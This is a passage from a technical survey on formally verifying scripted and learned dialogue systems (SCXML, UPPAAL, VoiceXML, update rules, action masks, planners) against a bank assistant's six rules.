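### Statecharts and SCXML

David Harel introduced statecharts in the 1980s to make diagrams of this kind more compact. In a statechart, one state can contain others. If the designer draws a box around Greeting, Identify and More, a single edge from the box to Transfer replaces the three separate edges for "a person". That edge also applies to any question later added inside the box.

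A statechart can also have parallel regions, which are active at the same time. If each of the five payment items has its own region of 12 states, the designer draws only 60 states to describe all 248,832 combinations. A third device, the history state, stores where the caller was when she left a box, so an assistant can answer a question about opening hours in the middle of the identification and then return to the right place.

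None of these devices adds expressive power to a finite graph, because a program can expand the chart into an ordinary graph, but the expansion can be very large. *Formal Verification of Multimodal Dialogs in Pervasive Environments* (Radomski, 2015) translates documents in SCXML, the W3C's markup language for statecharts, into the input language of the model checker SPIN. Its largest example is the user interface of Nvidia's Shield handheld games console. The chart has 58 states and 126 transitions, and the expanded version has 65,297 states and 878,723 transitions. The expanded version would have made a program of about 440 megabytes, and SPIN ran out of memory on inputs of this kind.

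Most of the growth came from five history states. Without them, the chart has only 464 combinations of active states, but the history has 168 possible contents. Radomski therefore stored the history in separate variables, so the program no longer had to spell out each combination of active states and history. This cut the program to about 2.5 megabytes, although the search still had to distinguish the histories. On a laptop processor of the time, preparing the checker then took under four and a half minutes, and a complete search of the console's state space took about nine more.

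SCXML also adds features that a statechart on paper lacks, such as variables, scripts and messages to other programs. Radomski proves that it can carry out any computation, so no checker can handle every SCXML document. The translation covers a restricted part of the language and passes 132 of the 182 official tests that apply to it. It excludes string joining and searching, open web connections, variables whose existence depends on the point the program has reached, and nested charts whose address the program computes at run time.

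Of the 50 failed tests, 27 depend on error messages that the platform produces at run time. Radomski considers most of these unimportant because they arise from faulty code that SPIN would reject anyway. The exception is a failure to reach an outside system. A bank would want to know what its assistant says when the database does not respond, but the checker examines that case only if someone adds a "lookup failed" event to the model. In general, the checker requires a closed system, so the model's author must list every event that can arrive from outside.

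The console's software also calls functions that the checker cannot run. Radomski replaced each call with a flag that records only that the call was made. If the bank did the same, it could check that the assistant always looks up a balance before reading one out, but not which figure the database returned.

### Checking chatbot flows in UPPAAL

Dialogue graphs returned in the 2010s with text chatbots, which used a classifier in place of the speech recogniser. Silva, Rodrigues and Canedo (2023), in *A Modeling Strategy for the Verification of Context-Oriented Chatbot Conversational Flows*, argue that such flows branch too much for tests to cover, and that a model checker can find design flaws before anyone writes the bot. They use UPPAAL, a model checker for finite-state machines with clocks. *An ontology-based chatbot for crises management* (2020) had already used UPPAAL on the state machine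 behind a coronavirus chatbot. Silva and colleagues add a general method, with templates and a mapping from parts of a chatbot to parts of an UPPAAL model.

UPPAAL's queries suit this kind of question. *LLM-based Framework for Generating and Verifying Parallel DEVS Statecharts* (2026) gives the two most basic ones. `A[] not deadlock` checks whether the system can ever get stuck, and `E<>` followed by the name of a state checks whether some run reaches that state. For the bank's graph, `E<> Bot.Balance` would check that callers can get their balance, and `A[] not Rule1.Violated` would check R1 once the designer has added its automaton to the model. The deadlock query requires End and Transfer to have edges back to themselves, since UPPAAL would otherwise count every finished call as a deadlock.

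The clocks are useful for R3, which requires a transfer after every request for a human. If a clock starts at the request, the designer can check a deadline measured in seconds. But UPPAAL supports only part of CTL and does not allow one temporal operator inside another, so it cannot express `AG EF transfer`, which states that a transfer to a person always remains reachable. SMV accepts that formula, and a backward search of the graph can check it quickly.

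Silva and colleagues evaluated the method with a few chatbot developers of varying expertise. Gatti and colleagues report that the example was a hotel-booking bot and that the learning curve was acceptable. The developers found the method helpful for prototyping, refining requirements, and working out branching logic that they could reuse in the finished bot. This is an encouraging sign that developers can use a model checker, but the opinions of a few participants are weak evidence that it would find more faults than testing does in the same number of hours.

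The larger limitation is that developers build the model by hand, which risks the mismatch Costantini describes. Radomski's translation avoids much of this problem because it starts from the document the system runs, though the console's scripts still needed some conversion by hand.

More recent work tries to make the model easier to build. In *UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), an LLM proposes and explains UPPAAL models in conversation with the user, and UPPAAL checks them against the rules but not against the bot. *Do You Understand How I Feel?* (2026), a study of therapy chatbots, instead extracts the model from recorded dialogues and sets the probability of each step by how often it occurs in the data. The model is therefore based on real conversations, but it omits any step that never occurs in the recordings, which could include the one that matters for R1.

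### The six rules in a finite graph

The bank's seven-node graph satisfies R1, as the search showed. R3 is just as easy to check, because every edge for "a person" leads directly to Transfer. If the bank added a node that says "please hold" and returns to itself while all the staff are busy, the checker would report a call that stays there forever. R3 would then hold only on the assumption that a staff member eventually becomes free.

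R2 allows the assistant to ask the same question at most three times in a row. A designer can enforce such a limit by drawing the question once for each attempt. McTear describes a directory service that gave up after two attempts at each step, so even its worst case ended after 30 turns. The bank's graph has no limit, and a checker would find that it breaks R2. A caller who asks for the opening hours four times hears "Anything else?" four times, with no other question in between. The bank probably wrote R2 for callers the assistant misunderstands and would rather change the rule than the graph, but it is better to find the conflict before launch.

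R4 requires the spoken balance to equal the one returned by the database, which the graph is too coarse to guarantee. It can guarantee that a lookup comes immediately before every time the assistant reads out the balance, but the code that inserts the figure into the sentence lies outside the graph.

To check R5, the ban on investment advice, before launch, a reviewer has to read each prompt together with the user inputs that lead to it. "Yes, you can do that today" is harmless after a question about changing an address, but not after "Should I move my savings into shares?" A finite graph makes this check possible because it lists all the prompts and the inputs that lead to them.

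R6 forbids treating callers differently because of their names. If no edge depends on the name, as in the bank's graph, even the strict version holds, and a program can confirm this by checking the edge conditions. A graph that asks for names can easily break it. McTear's directory service needed extra turns for names that sound like other names and for first names with several variants. If a graph handled callers' own names the same way, some customers would have longer calls than others.

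## VoiceXML and dialogues that contain program code

In VoiceXML, the designer writes a form with blank fields, and a standard algorithm selects during the call which field to ask about next, so she does not have to draw a separate state for every combination of answers. She can also store values, count failed attempts and add program code.

VoiceXML grew out of a 1995 project at AT&T. By 1998 AT&T, Lucent, Motorola and IBM all had similar languages, and they set up the VoiceXML Forum to agree on one. W3C's *Voice Extensible Markup Language (VoiceXML) Version 2.0* (2004) made the language a web standard.

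### Forms, fields and grammars

A VoiceXML form is a list of items, each with a variable that starts out empty. A field is an item that asks for one answer and stores it. A block speaks or runs code without waiting for an answer. Here is a simplified form for the bank assistant:

```xml
<form id="balance">
  <grammar src="identity.grxml"/>
  <initial name="start">
    <prompt>Please say your date of birth and phone number.</prompt>
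  </initial>
  <field name="birth_date">
    <prompt>What is your date of birth?</prompt>
  </field>
  <field name="phone">
    <prompt>What is your phone number?</prompt>
  </field>
  <subdialog name="account" src="lookup" namelist="birth_date phone"/>
  <block name="say_balance" cond="account.matched">
    Your balance is <value expr="account.balance"/>.
  </block>
  <field name="more">
    <prompt>Anything else?</prompt>
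    <option>repeat</option>
    <option>no</option>
  </field>
</form>
```

The `initial` item asks an open question, and the two fields after it collect anything the caller leaves out. The `subdialog` item works like a function call. It pauses the form, sends the date of birth and phone number to the bank's server, and stores the results in `account`. If the server returns the balance whether or not the details match, R1 (no balance before verification) depends entirely on the condition attached to `say_balance`.

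The grammar in the second line lists the words and phrases that the speech recogniser listens for. Developers write grammars in a companion standard, which Cover Pages (2004) describes as key to VoiceXML's speech recognition. If the caller says something outside the grammar, the platform reports a `nomatch` event. The designer therefore decides before launch everything the assistant can understand. This makes checking easier because a checker has to consider only the values that the grammars can produce, although a six-digit account number alone has a million possible values.

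The stored value can differ from what the caller said. In one of W3C's examples, a restaurant's script records an order for frog legs as `chicken`, so a rule about chicken orders would also apply to orders for frog legs.

### How the form interpretation algorithm works

The form interpretation algorithm repeats three phases until the script jumps elsewhere or no item is left to visit:

- Select: it picks the first item, in file order, whose variable is empty and whose condition, if it has one, is true.
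- Collect: it plays the item's prompt, switches on the relevant grammars, and waits for an answer or for an event such as silence.
- Process: it stores the values from the answer and runs any code attached to them, or it runs the handler for the event.

Suppose a caller answers the opening question with both her date of birth and her phone number.

1. The algorithm selects `start` and plays the opening prompt. The form's grammar extracts two values from her answer, and the algorithm stores them in `birth_date` and `phone`. It also marks `start` as finished, as it does whenever an answer fills at least one field.
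2. It skips the two fields, which are now full, and selects `account`. The server reports a match and a balance of £412.50.
3. `say_balance` is still empty and its condition is true, so the assistant reads out the balance.
4. The only empty item left is `more`, so the assistant asks "Anything else?"

If she had given only her date of birth, the second pass would have selected `phone` and asked for it. These six items cover every order in which callers might answer. Likewise, the regular payment that needed 248,832 states in a graph needs little more than five fields in VoiceXML, although a model checker may still have to search all the combinations.

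The designer does have to know the algorithm well, because the condition on `say_balance` applies only when the algorithm selects the next item itself. According to Microsoft's *Appendix C -- The Form Interpretation Algorithm*, the algorithm skips an item if its condition is false or its variable already has a value. But W3C specifies that a `goto` command naming an item goes there even if the item's condition is false.

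Suppose the designer uses such a command to handle the answer "repeat", so that callers can hear their balance again. This works for verified callers. But if a caller's details did not match, the algorithm skips `say_balance` and asks "Anything else?" If that caller then says "repeat", the assistant reads out a balance they are not entitled to hear. To find this fault, a checker needs an accurate model of the algorithm as well as the script.

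### Features that go beyond a finite graph

W3C's description of a VoiceXML application as a finite state machine covers only the caller's position among the forms and menus. Stored values also affect what the assistant does next, and the language does not limit how many different values there can be.

VoiceXML also counts how often it has prompted for each field, and an event handler can depend on the count. *Analysing Interactive Voice Services* (Turner, 2004) gives an example with handlers for counts 1, 2 and 4. The first runs on the first attempt, the second on attempts two and three, and the last from the fourth attempt onwards. The counter has no upper limit, but this script distinguishes only three ranges, so a finite graph could specify the same behaviour.

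Subdialogues can call other subdialogues. If one can call itself, the stack of paused forms can grow without limit, and checking requires methods for pushdown systems. However, a subdialogue cannot read or change the variables of the form that called it, and everything it stores disappears when it finishes, except for the values it explicitly returns. This makes checking easier, because a checker can determine exactly what passes between the form and the subdialogue.

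Scripts may also contain ECMAScript, the standardised core of JavaScript. Because ECMAScript allows unrestricted computation, no procedure can check even R1 for every VoiceXML script. A bank can avoid much of the difficulty by using ECMAScript only for simple tasks such as comparing two values.

Dependence on the server is harder to avoid. A script can send the caller's answers to a web server, which may generate a new VoiceXML document in reply. W3C expects this, and its design principles place the general logic of the service, including the generation and sequencing of dialogues, outside the VoiceXML interpreter. In such a system, nobody has the complete script before the call, so checking the bank's stored files covers only part of the conversation, even if every file is simple.

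### Turner's translation into LOTOS

W3C lists well-defined semantics among VoiceXML's design principles, but Kenneth Turner, a computer scientist at the University of Stirling, found the language loosely defined. In *Specifying and Realising Interactive Voice Services*, Turner (2003) reports that he sometimes had to run a commercial product to find out what a construct might mean, and that even the product behaved implausibly. In his 2004 paper, he adds that VoiceXML does not define what happens when the conditions of two event handlers overlap.

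W3C's text partly supports the complaint. For example, it lets each platform choose the scope in which to handle errors that occur during a move between documents. Two platforms can therefore run the same script differently, and a check based on one may not hold for the other.

Turner also found no formal way to check a VoiceXML script. Developers ran their scripts and debugged them by hand. His alternative was CRESS, a graphical notation in which the designer draws the service as a diagram. The CRESS tools translate the diagram into VoiceXML, which runs the service, and into LOTOS, an internationally standardised language for describing processes that exchange messages. This avoids the usual risk that a hand-built model differs from the real system, provided the two translations agree.

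The translation into LOTOS has to reproduce much of a VoiceXML interpreter, including a recogniser that accepts text in place of speech. A script can compute the name of an event during the call, for instance by appending the cause of a failure to `login.failure.`, so the translator has to work out in advance which handlers could apply. The translator cannot handle VoiceXML that a server generates during the call, and it supports only server programs that return either no result or a computed value.

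In 2003 Turner expected a model checker to verify rules similar to the bank's. His examples were that an account must not be debited without the correct PIN, that the same prompt must not be issued more than three times, and that a call must end with a goodbye. By 2004 he had concluded that this was infeasible because the state space is usually infinite. Events can carry any text, and the dialogue can repeat itself indefinitely. Repetition alone would not make the state space infinite, since the bank's seven-node graph has loops too. But each time a VoiceXML dialogue repeats a prompt, the prompt count rises, which creates a new state to check.

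### Observer processes and the charity dialogue

Turner therefore used observer processes. An observer runs alongside the dialogue, and an event can occur only if the observer allows it. To catch endless repetition, the observer records the latest request for input and how many times in a row the dialogue has made it. When the count reaches a limit, the observer blocks the next repetition and the system gets stuck. A search tool then looks for stuck states and prints the events that led to them. The observer works like the automaton for R1, except that it blocks the forbidden event, while the automaton moves to a state called Violated.

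Turner tried this on a dialogue for donating to charity by telephone. The caller chooses UNICEF, WWF or the Red Cross and then gives an amount in dollars. With a limit of three and a search depth of 15 events, the tool found several ways for the dialogue to get stuck. In one, the caller presses an invalid key, causes an invalid event, and then names a charity that isn't on the list. Each time, the assistant says it did not recognise the input. It has now asked "Which charity?" three times, and the observer blocks the fourth. Without the observer, the dialogue could repeat the question forever, which breaks R2 (the same question at most three times in a row). The fault is easy to overlook, and Turner's 2003 paper had challenged readers to find the loop in an almost identical diagram.

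Whether a search finds a breach can depend on its depth. With a limit of five, the caller would need at least 16 events to reach the blocked prompt (the introduction, then five rounds of question, answer and error message), so a search to depth 15 would have found nothing. An observer can therefore reveal a breach in an infinite system, but a search that finds none rules out breaches only within that depth.

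Turner's diagrams include a partial remedy, a shared introduction that ends the call after three silent or unrecognised responses. It does not cover requests for help. The event-handling code in the 2003 paper sends every such request to the same handler, however many times the caller has asked, so a caller who keeps saying "help" can still hear the same question indefinitely.

### Scenario tests and a clash between two features

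Writing an observer requires knowledge of LOTOS, so Turner created MUSTARD, a language for describing test conversations, for designers who lack it. A MUSTARD test gives the caller's inputs and either the responses that must follow or, in a refusal test, a response that must not follow. In one refusal test, the caller chooses the Red Cross, offers $30 and answers "no" when the assistant asks whether to proceed. The test passes only if the assistant does not send the donation to the server. The tests work even on infinite systems because each one follows a particular conversation.

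They are well suited to finding clashes between parts of a dialogue designed by different people. In CRESS, a feature is an addition that runs automatically when a certain event is about to happen. Before the assistant submits a donation, a feature called Confirm asks the caller whether to proceed. If she says no, it clears her answers so that she can start again. Turner then added Restart, which asks the caller whether she really wants to start over before anything is cleared. If she doesn't, it submits the donation.

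With Restart added, a caller who says no to both questions makes the donation she has just declined, even though Restart looks sensible by itself. An existing test for Confirm began to fail once Restart was added, so the designer could find the clash by rerunning the old tests, without having to foresee it. Those tests would have missed a clash that none of them exercised.

Turner describes other clashes of this kind. If one feature adds a question about an amount while another is listening for a PIN, "2500" could be an answer to either. If a feature inserts a new choice near the top of a menu, the keys for all later choices may change.

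### Four care dialogues and their state spaces

Seven years later, Turner did get a model checker to work on dialogues of this kind. *Rigorous Development of Prompting Dialogues* (Turner, Gillespie and McMichael, 2011) studied four dialogues that guide people with cognitive impairments through checking blood sugar, washing hands, putting on an artificial leg and making a strawberry smoothie. The assistant gives an instruction, asks whether the user has managed it, and offers help if not.

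The rules were written in CLOVE, a language that hides the underlying logic from the designer. The designer can state that something is `possible`, meaning it happens on some path, or `inevitable`, meaning it happens on all paths. The tools check some general properties, such as whether the dialogue always exits normally, without input from the designer.

Turner and colleagues had to simplify the models in three steps before they could check any of them. They first limited the user's answers to yes and no, while still allowing silence and unrecognised input. Even then, the hand-washing dialogue, which has only 32 nodes in its diagram, exceeded the checker's limit of 2³², or about 4.3 billion, states or transitions.

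Much of the problem was that the model stored every earlier answer. Twenty-one questions, each unanswered or answered yes or no, have up to 10.5 billion combinations. The care dialogues never use an earlier answer, because the people they serve may not remember giving it, so the second step was to store only one answer at a time. The third step was to remove the prompt count, which these dialogues don't use either.

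| Dialogue | Nodes in diagram | States with yes/no answers | States with one stored answer | States without the prompt count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwash | 32 | Over the limit | 97,653 | Not reported |
| Limb | 112 | Over the limit | 561,770 | 753 |
| Smoothie | 196 | Over the limit | Over the limit | 6,853 |

Removing the prompt count made the Limb dialogue's state space about 750 times smaller. Turner and colleagues state that an unlimited prompt count makes the state space infinite, so something in the tools must have capped the count to produce the figure of 561,770 states. After the third step, generating the states for Limb took ten minutes, and checking each rule took 7 to 13 seconds.

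In 2004 Turner considered restricting the values in a model but rejected the idea for voice services, because the suitable values depend on the question. Restricting them later worked for the care dialogues because every question has the same two answers. With about seven states per node, the final model of Limb is close to an ordinary dialogue graph. The dialogue never needed more than that, and most of the original state space came from VoiceXML features it did not use. This supports the earlier point that the difficulty of checking depends on the script as well as the language.

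### What the analysis found

One of the three researchers, McMichael, drew the diagrams from existing dialogues, while Turner independently wrote the rules and 62 tests, which had up to 202 exchanges each. The dialogues had already received a lot of attention, and the one for Limb had gone through 17 rounds of refinement and a clinical trial.

The analysis still found faults. Some branches in the smoothie dialogue led to the wrong place, an error already in the original. Elsewhere, the diagrams cleared earlier answers incorrectly, so part of the dialogue would not repeat properly. The wording was also inconsistent, with "Can you put the liner on?" in one place and "Can you put on the liner?" in another, which could confuse the intended users. The tests revealed these inconsistencies because they contained the wording Turner expected, which the dialogues did not always match.

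Turner and colleagues call the errors fairly minor. Finding any in such well-tested dialogues is encouraging, but they do not report how many were found by the model checker and how many by the tests. A scripted test can reveal the kinds of wording problems and wrong branches they found, so the study is better evidence for systematic checking in general than for model checking in particular. Turner and colleagues also expect that writing rules for the model checker will remain a specialised task.

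### Which rules the simplifications put out of reach

The simplifications did not change the behaviour of the care dialogues, but they would change the bank's. The effect would be greatest on R2, which a VoiceXML designer would normally enforce with a handler that transfers the caller after the third failed attempt. Without a prompt count, the model cannot represent when that handler runs, so it would include calls in which the assistant repeats a question forever. The checker would then report a violation that could not happen in the real system.

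The checker could still apply R2 to the care dialogues by adding its own counter, and it would find real violations. For example, a user who keeps answering that she hasn't found the clip on her chair hears the same question each time. Turner and colleagues rely on people giving up after a few repetitions, and the dialogues also let the user stop and ask someone for help.

R2, however, requires only a bounded count. The bank's handler has to distinguish the first, second, third, and later attempts, so the model can use a counter that stops at four. If the script resets the counter at each new question, it multiplies the number of states by at most four. That would take a dialogue the size of Limb from 753 states to about 3,000. Removing the count was convenient for dialogues that ignored it, but a bank could keep the part it needs and still have a very small model.

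Storing only one answer could make a check of R1 unreliable. If the assistant verifies the caller once and remembers the result for the rest of the call, the answer to "Anything else?" would overwrite that result in the model. The bank would need a separate yes-or-no variable for verification, which at most doubles the number of states. Limiting answers to yes and no also removes the amounts that R4 compares and the names that matter for R6.

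### The six rules in VoiceXML

The designer can easily guarantee R1 by putting the test for a successful match inside the block that speaks the balance, so that even a direct jump to the block runs the test. This works if no other command in the script speaks a balance and no other code can change the result of the match. If a server can supply new documents during the call, the bank has to check those too.

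R2 is simple to express with VoiceXML's counts and can be verified using a model with a capped counter. The designer has to cover requests for help as well as silence and unrecognised answers.

VoiceXML has a feature called a link that helps with R3 (a transfer after every request for a human). A single link in an application's main document can recognize "operator" when a caller says it in any of the others. But a designer can make a field modal, which disables every grammar except the field's own. A caller who says "operator" there gets an error message, and the monitor detects no violation of R3 because the system never records a request for a human. A program can list the modal fields before launch so that the designer can add "operator" to their grammars.

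R3 also depends on the kind of transfer. In what W3C calls a blind transfer, the platform disconnects from the call without finding out whether anyone answered. In a bridge transfer, it stays connected and can report that the line was busy or that nobody picked up, so the script can try again. With blind transfers, a check can show only that every recognised request leads to a transfer attempt.

VoiceXML handles R4 (the spoken balance equals the one the database last returned) better than a plain graph does. The bank's form speaks `account.balance`, the value the server returned, and a program can confirm that no code changes it in between. Verifying R4 becomes harder if the script does calculations with the balance before the form speaks it.

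As with a graph, a reviewer can check R5, the ban on investment advice, by reading the prompts in the script. The grammars also help, because a caller's question about shares gets no answer unless the designer has provided for it. Neither safeguard covers text that the server inserts into a prompt during the call.

R6 requires equal treatment of callers who differ only in name. The bank's form has no field for a name, so nothing in the form can depend on one. But the server can look up the name from the phone number and return a different document for some customers. To check R6 before launch, the bank would have to examine the server's code, or at least test it with pairs of customer records that are identical except for the name.

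## Dialogue managers built on rules, examples and learned choices

A VoiceXML form accepts answers in any order, but only once the call has reached that form, and callers don't always wait until then to give information. A customer who opens with "flights to Paris" has given a destination and a means of transport before the system knows whether she wants a price, a timetable or a booking. From the late 1990s, researchers built more flexible dialogue managers, the components that decide what a system does next. Some wrote rules that react to a detailed record of the conversation. Others trained statistical models to choose the next step, or used a planning program to generate the dialogue graph.

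### Update rules over an information state

Larsson and Traum (2000), in *Information state and dialogue management in the TRINDI Dialogue Move Engine Toolkit*, call the record of the conversation the information state. In their simplest example it has a private part, with the system's beliefs and an agenda of things to do, and a shared part, with the agreed facts, the latest move and a stack of open questions. Update rules change this record. Each has conditions and effects, and the rule `integrateSysAsk`, which runs after the system has asked something, looks like this in words:

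- Conditions: the latest move was to ask question Q, and the top item on the agenda is to raise Q.
- Effects: take that item off the agenda, and put Q on top of the stack of open questions.

Suppose the system asks "Where do you want to go?" Before the rule fires, the agenda contains "raise the destination" and the stack is empty. Afterwards the agenda is empty and the destination question is on the stack. When the user replies "Malvern", another rule checks that this answers the question on top of the stack, removes that question and records the destination.

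GoDiS, a system built with the toolkit, can also handle answers to questions it hasn't asked yet. In a travel agency conversation that Larsson and Traum quote, the agent asks which month the customer wants to travel in, and the customer gives a date and adds "as cheap as possible". No question about price is open, but the agent was planning to ask one. A GoDiS rule moves that question from the plan to the stack, and the ordinary rule for answers then handles the customer's reply, so the designer doesn't have to draw an edge for this case.

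The rules can combine in ways that nobody wrote down, which makes the system flexible but also hard to predict. Several rules may apply at once, and firing one can make another applicable. *A type theoretic approach to information state update in issue based dialogue*, which describes later work in the same tradition, notes that a single utterance generally triggers a series of updates. Their order depends on a separate update strategy. Larsson and Traum list several strategies, such as repeatedly taking the first rule that applies, trying every rule in sequence, or choosing by probability. They acknowledge that a designer may have to adapt the rules to the strategy to guarantee a particular order.

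For example, suppose Anna has verified herself to the bank's assistant and then asks, "And how much is in Ben's account?" The system records Ben's account as the current one and puts the balance question on the stack. Two rules now apply:

- Answer: if the balance question is on top and the caller is verified, read out the balance of the current account and remove the question.
- Reset: if the current account has changed since the verification, mark the caller as unverified.

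If Reset fires first, Answer no longer applies, and the assistant can ask for Ben's details. If Answer fires first, Anna hears Ben's balance. With the "first rule that applies" strategy, a colleague can break R1 (no balance before verification) just by reordering the file, even though both rules look sensible. If five rules apply at once, they could fire in up to 120 orders, not counting the rules they trigger.

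A program can follow a fixed strategy exactly, so the firing order is mainly a problem for human readers. The size of the state is a bigger problem for programs. Larsson and Traum point out that any finite graph is easy to rewrite as an information state, by storing the number of the current node, but that the reverse may be difficult because information states need not be finite. Even their simple example has two stacks, the agenda and the open questions, while the algorithms for pushdown systems assume a single stack. With two unlimited stacks, rules can imitate Minsky's two counters, so no procedure can check R1 for every set of rules.

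The bank can still guarantee R1 by adding a condition to Answer that the verified customer owns the current account. The rule is then safe whatever order the rules run in, with the same caveats as a test inside a VoiceXML block. R3 (a transfer after every request for a human) is harder to guarantee because it depends on all the rules together. A transfer can stay on the agenda indefinitely if other rules keep putting new items on top of it.

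### Learned choices within hand-written limits

Designers who write update rules must decide for themselves when it is worth confirming a speech recogniser's output. Statistical models can learn this from experience. One such model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), assigns a probability to each possible state of the conversation, including what the caller wants. Training then searches for the actions with the highest total reward.

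Jason Williams developed a system of this kind at AT&T for a telephone dialler covering 50,000 employees. It lost one point for each thing it said or asked, gained 20 points for putting the caller through to the right person, and lost 20 for the wrong one. Williams (2008), in *Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems*, points out that a business needs guarantees, which rewards don't provide because they express preferences.

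Suppose the bank adopted the same scoring and deducted 20 points for giving a balance to the wrong person. A two-turn verification loses two points, while skipping it loses 20 × (1 − *p*) points on average, where *p* is the probability that the caller is genuine. A system that maximises its score will therefore skip the check whenever *p* is above 0.9. Raising the penalty to 2,000 points moves this threshold to 0.999, whereas R1 applies whatever the value of *p*.

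Williams therefore ran a conventional, hand-written controller alongside the POMDP. At each turn the controller nominated one or more permitted actions, and the POMDP chose among them. The dialler had to ask for a name first, and it could transfer a call only after trying to confirm the name.

In simulation, the restricted and unrestricted versions completed about the same share of calls after enough training, and both did better than the hand-written controller alone. The restricted version needed far fewer training dialogues to reach that level, and its results varied less between training runs. But Williams trained and tested the systems on the same simulator, so the results are weak evidence of how they would perform with real callers.

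Williams, Asadi and Zweig (2017), in *Hybrid Code Networks*, apply the same idea to a neural network. The network gives a probability to each action on a fixed list. The developer's code can supply an action mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which actions are permitted at that moment. The system multiplies the two lists and rescales the result so that it adds up to one. For an unverified caller who asks for her balance, the numbers might be:

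| Action | Network's probability | Mask | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ask_id` | 0.2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| `say_balance` | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| `transfer` | 0.1 | 1 | 0.33 |

The network strongly favours an action that would break R1, but the mask blocks it and the assistant asks for identification instead. The mask gives `say_balance` zero probability unless the variable `verified` is true. That variable starts out false, and only the event `verify(match)` makes it true. The system never takes an action with zero probability, so every `say_balance` comes after a `verify(match)`. This proof holds whatever the network has learned, and a model checker can likewise assume that the network may pick any permitted action.

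The mask and the code that supplies its inputs must then be correct. In a Hybrid Code Network, the developer's code also links names in the conversation to rows in a database. If that code picks the wrong row, the mask may allow the assistant to read out the wrong customer's balance.

The developer can also leave the mask out. Williams and colleagues consider programmed constraints essential in some cases, such as a bank that requires customers to log in before they see account information. But they wrote no mask when they tested their method on two of Microsoft's customer-support services, for forgotten passwords and inaccessible accounts, because any question could reasonably follow any other. The network therefore had no guarantee about the order of its actions, but after about 30 training dialogues it did better than the existing rule-based system.

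Masks can enforce some of the bank's other rules. For R2 (the same question at most three times in a row), the mask forbids asking it again after the third attempt. For R3, it forbids everything except `transfer` once the caller has asked for a human. Such masks can conflict. After a caller has failed to identify herself three times, R1 forbids giving the balance and R2 forbids asking again, so no action is left unless the designer has permitted a transfer or a goodbye. A checker should confirm that the mask always permits at least one action.

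A mask restricts the network's choices but does not ensure that the permitted ones are good. On a set of restaurant dialogues with real people, fewer than 2% of the network's dialogues matched the reference at every turn, with or without a mask. The rate was low partly because the training and test dialogues came from systems with different policies.

R5, the ban on investment advice, is harder to check here than in a dialogue graph. The system's replies come from a fixed list of templates. The restaurant test had 58, few enough that a bank employee could read them all. But the network can use any permitted template after any input, so the list doesn't show which questions a reply might follow.

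R6 (equal treatment of callers who differ only in name) is also at risk. The network takes the caller's words as input, so it can learn to respond differently to different names. The mask won't prevent this if it permits both responses. The bank would have to remove names from everything the network receives.

### Dialogue graphs generated from declared actions

Automated planning keeps the finite graph but has a program draw it. Muise, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019), in *Planning for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, describe a tool from IBM in which the designer declares what the assistant can do, what each action requires and how it might turn out. A simple version of the bank's assistant needs four actions:

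| Action | Requires | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| `ask_id` | The caller's details are unknown | Details known; answer not understood |
| `verify` | The details are known | Caller verified; transfer needed |
| `say_balance` | The caller is verified | Goal reached |
| `transfer` | A transfer is needed | Goal reached |

The planner looks for a graph that handles every outcome. In this example, the graph starts with `ask_id`, repeats it if the answer was unclear, and otherwise goes on to `verify`. A match leads to `say_balance` and a mismatch to `transfer`.

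The graph soon becomes larger than most people would want to draw as more actions are added. Muise and colleagues declared seven actions and eight variables for a car inspection assistant, and the planner produced a graph with 63 nodes and 272 edges. This is still small for a model checker, since combining those nodes with R1's three-state automaton would give at most 189 pairs to search.

The declarations resemble a rule language, since the requirement "the caller is verified" restricts `say_balance` wherever it occurs. Unlike a formula in temporal logic, they also contain enough information to generate the conversation. The colleague who added a shortcut to the dialogue graph broke R1 by accident. A planner cannot add such a shortcut while the requirement is in place, but if the designer forgets the requirement, a plan that goes straight to the balance is valid.

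In *Generating Dialogue Agents via Automated Planning*, Botea, Muise and colleagues (2019) set out two guarantees of a valid plan. First, whenever the conversation reaches an action, everything the action requires is true. Second, from every point the conversation can reach, some sequence of outcomes leads to a goal. The second guarantee, `AG EF goal` in CTL, does not ensure that the conversation will actually reach a goal.

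To conclude that it will, we have to assume fairness, which means roughly that every outcome has some chance of occurring each time the assistant takes the action. If each attempt at `ask_id` had an independent 80% chance of success, five failures in a row would happen in only about 0.03% of calls. But a caller who can't remember which phone number she gave the bank will fail every time. Muise and colleagues acknowledge that repeating a question doesn't produce the desired answer in the long run. The assumption is more reasonable for actions such as retrying a request to a busy web server until it responds.

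The planner therefore accepts the plan for the bank's assistant, but the plan breaks R2 because `ask_id` can repeat forever. Muise and colleagues suggest giving such an action a guard, a condition that the action switches off when used. With three guards, one per attempt, the assistant can ask three times and then has to do something else. The declarations above allow no other action at that point, since `transfer` requires a failed verification. The planner would find no valid plan, and the designer would learn before launch that she hadn't provided for these callers.

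The planner represents whether the assistant has a value, such as a date of birth, but not what the value is. It can't check R4 (the spoken balance equals the one the database last returned), or whether the verified customer owns the account, unless the designer adds a condition for the result of each comparison. Another component stores the values, runs the plan and uses an intent classifier to decide which outcome has occurred. A classification error has the same effect as a speech recognition error in a hand-drawn graph.

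The tool helps with R6 by letting the assistant send a web service only the information listed in the action's requirements. A reviewer can therefore see from the declarations whether a service receives the caller's name.

Botea and colleagues see it as a major advantage that a designer can change one action and have the program regenerate every plan that uses it. But a regenerated plan may put existing prompts in new places. If a bank employee has checked each prompt in its context for R5, she'll have to check the affected ones again.

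### Intents, stories and rules

Most companies that built chatbots in the late 2010s used ready-made platforms. *Model-driven chatbot development* (Pérez-Soler, Guerra and de Lara, 2020) compared 15 of them and found that ten relied on intents, which are categories of user request such as "asks for balance". On many of these platforms, the developer writes a few example phrases for each intent, and a classifier learns to recognise similar ones. A fallback intent covers utterances that match no other intent.

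Google's Dialogflow platform links intents through contexts, which one intent can switch on and another can require. If "asks for balance" requires a context called `verified`, that requirement works like a condition on a planner's action. But the answer may come from a program on the bank's server, which a check of the Dialogflow files does not cover.

In Rasa, the developer writes stories, which are sample conversations made up of intents and the bot's responses. Gatti and colleagues explain that Rasa uses these stories to train policies, which score every possible next action. A policy can choose an action that no story contains at that point, so their description of the stories file as containing all the paths a conversation can follow is too strong. Even if every story puts verification before the balance, and so satisfies R1, the bot may still violate it.

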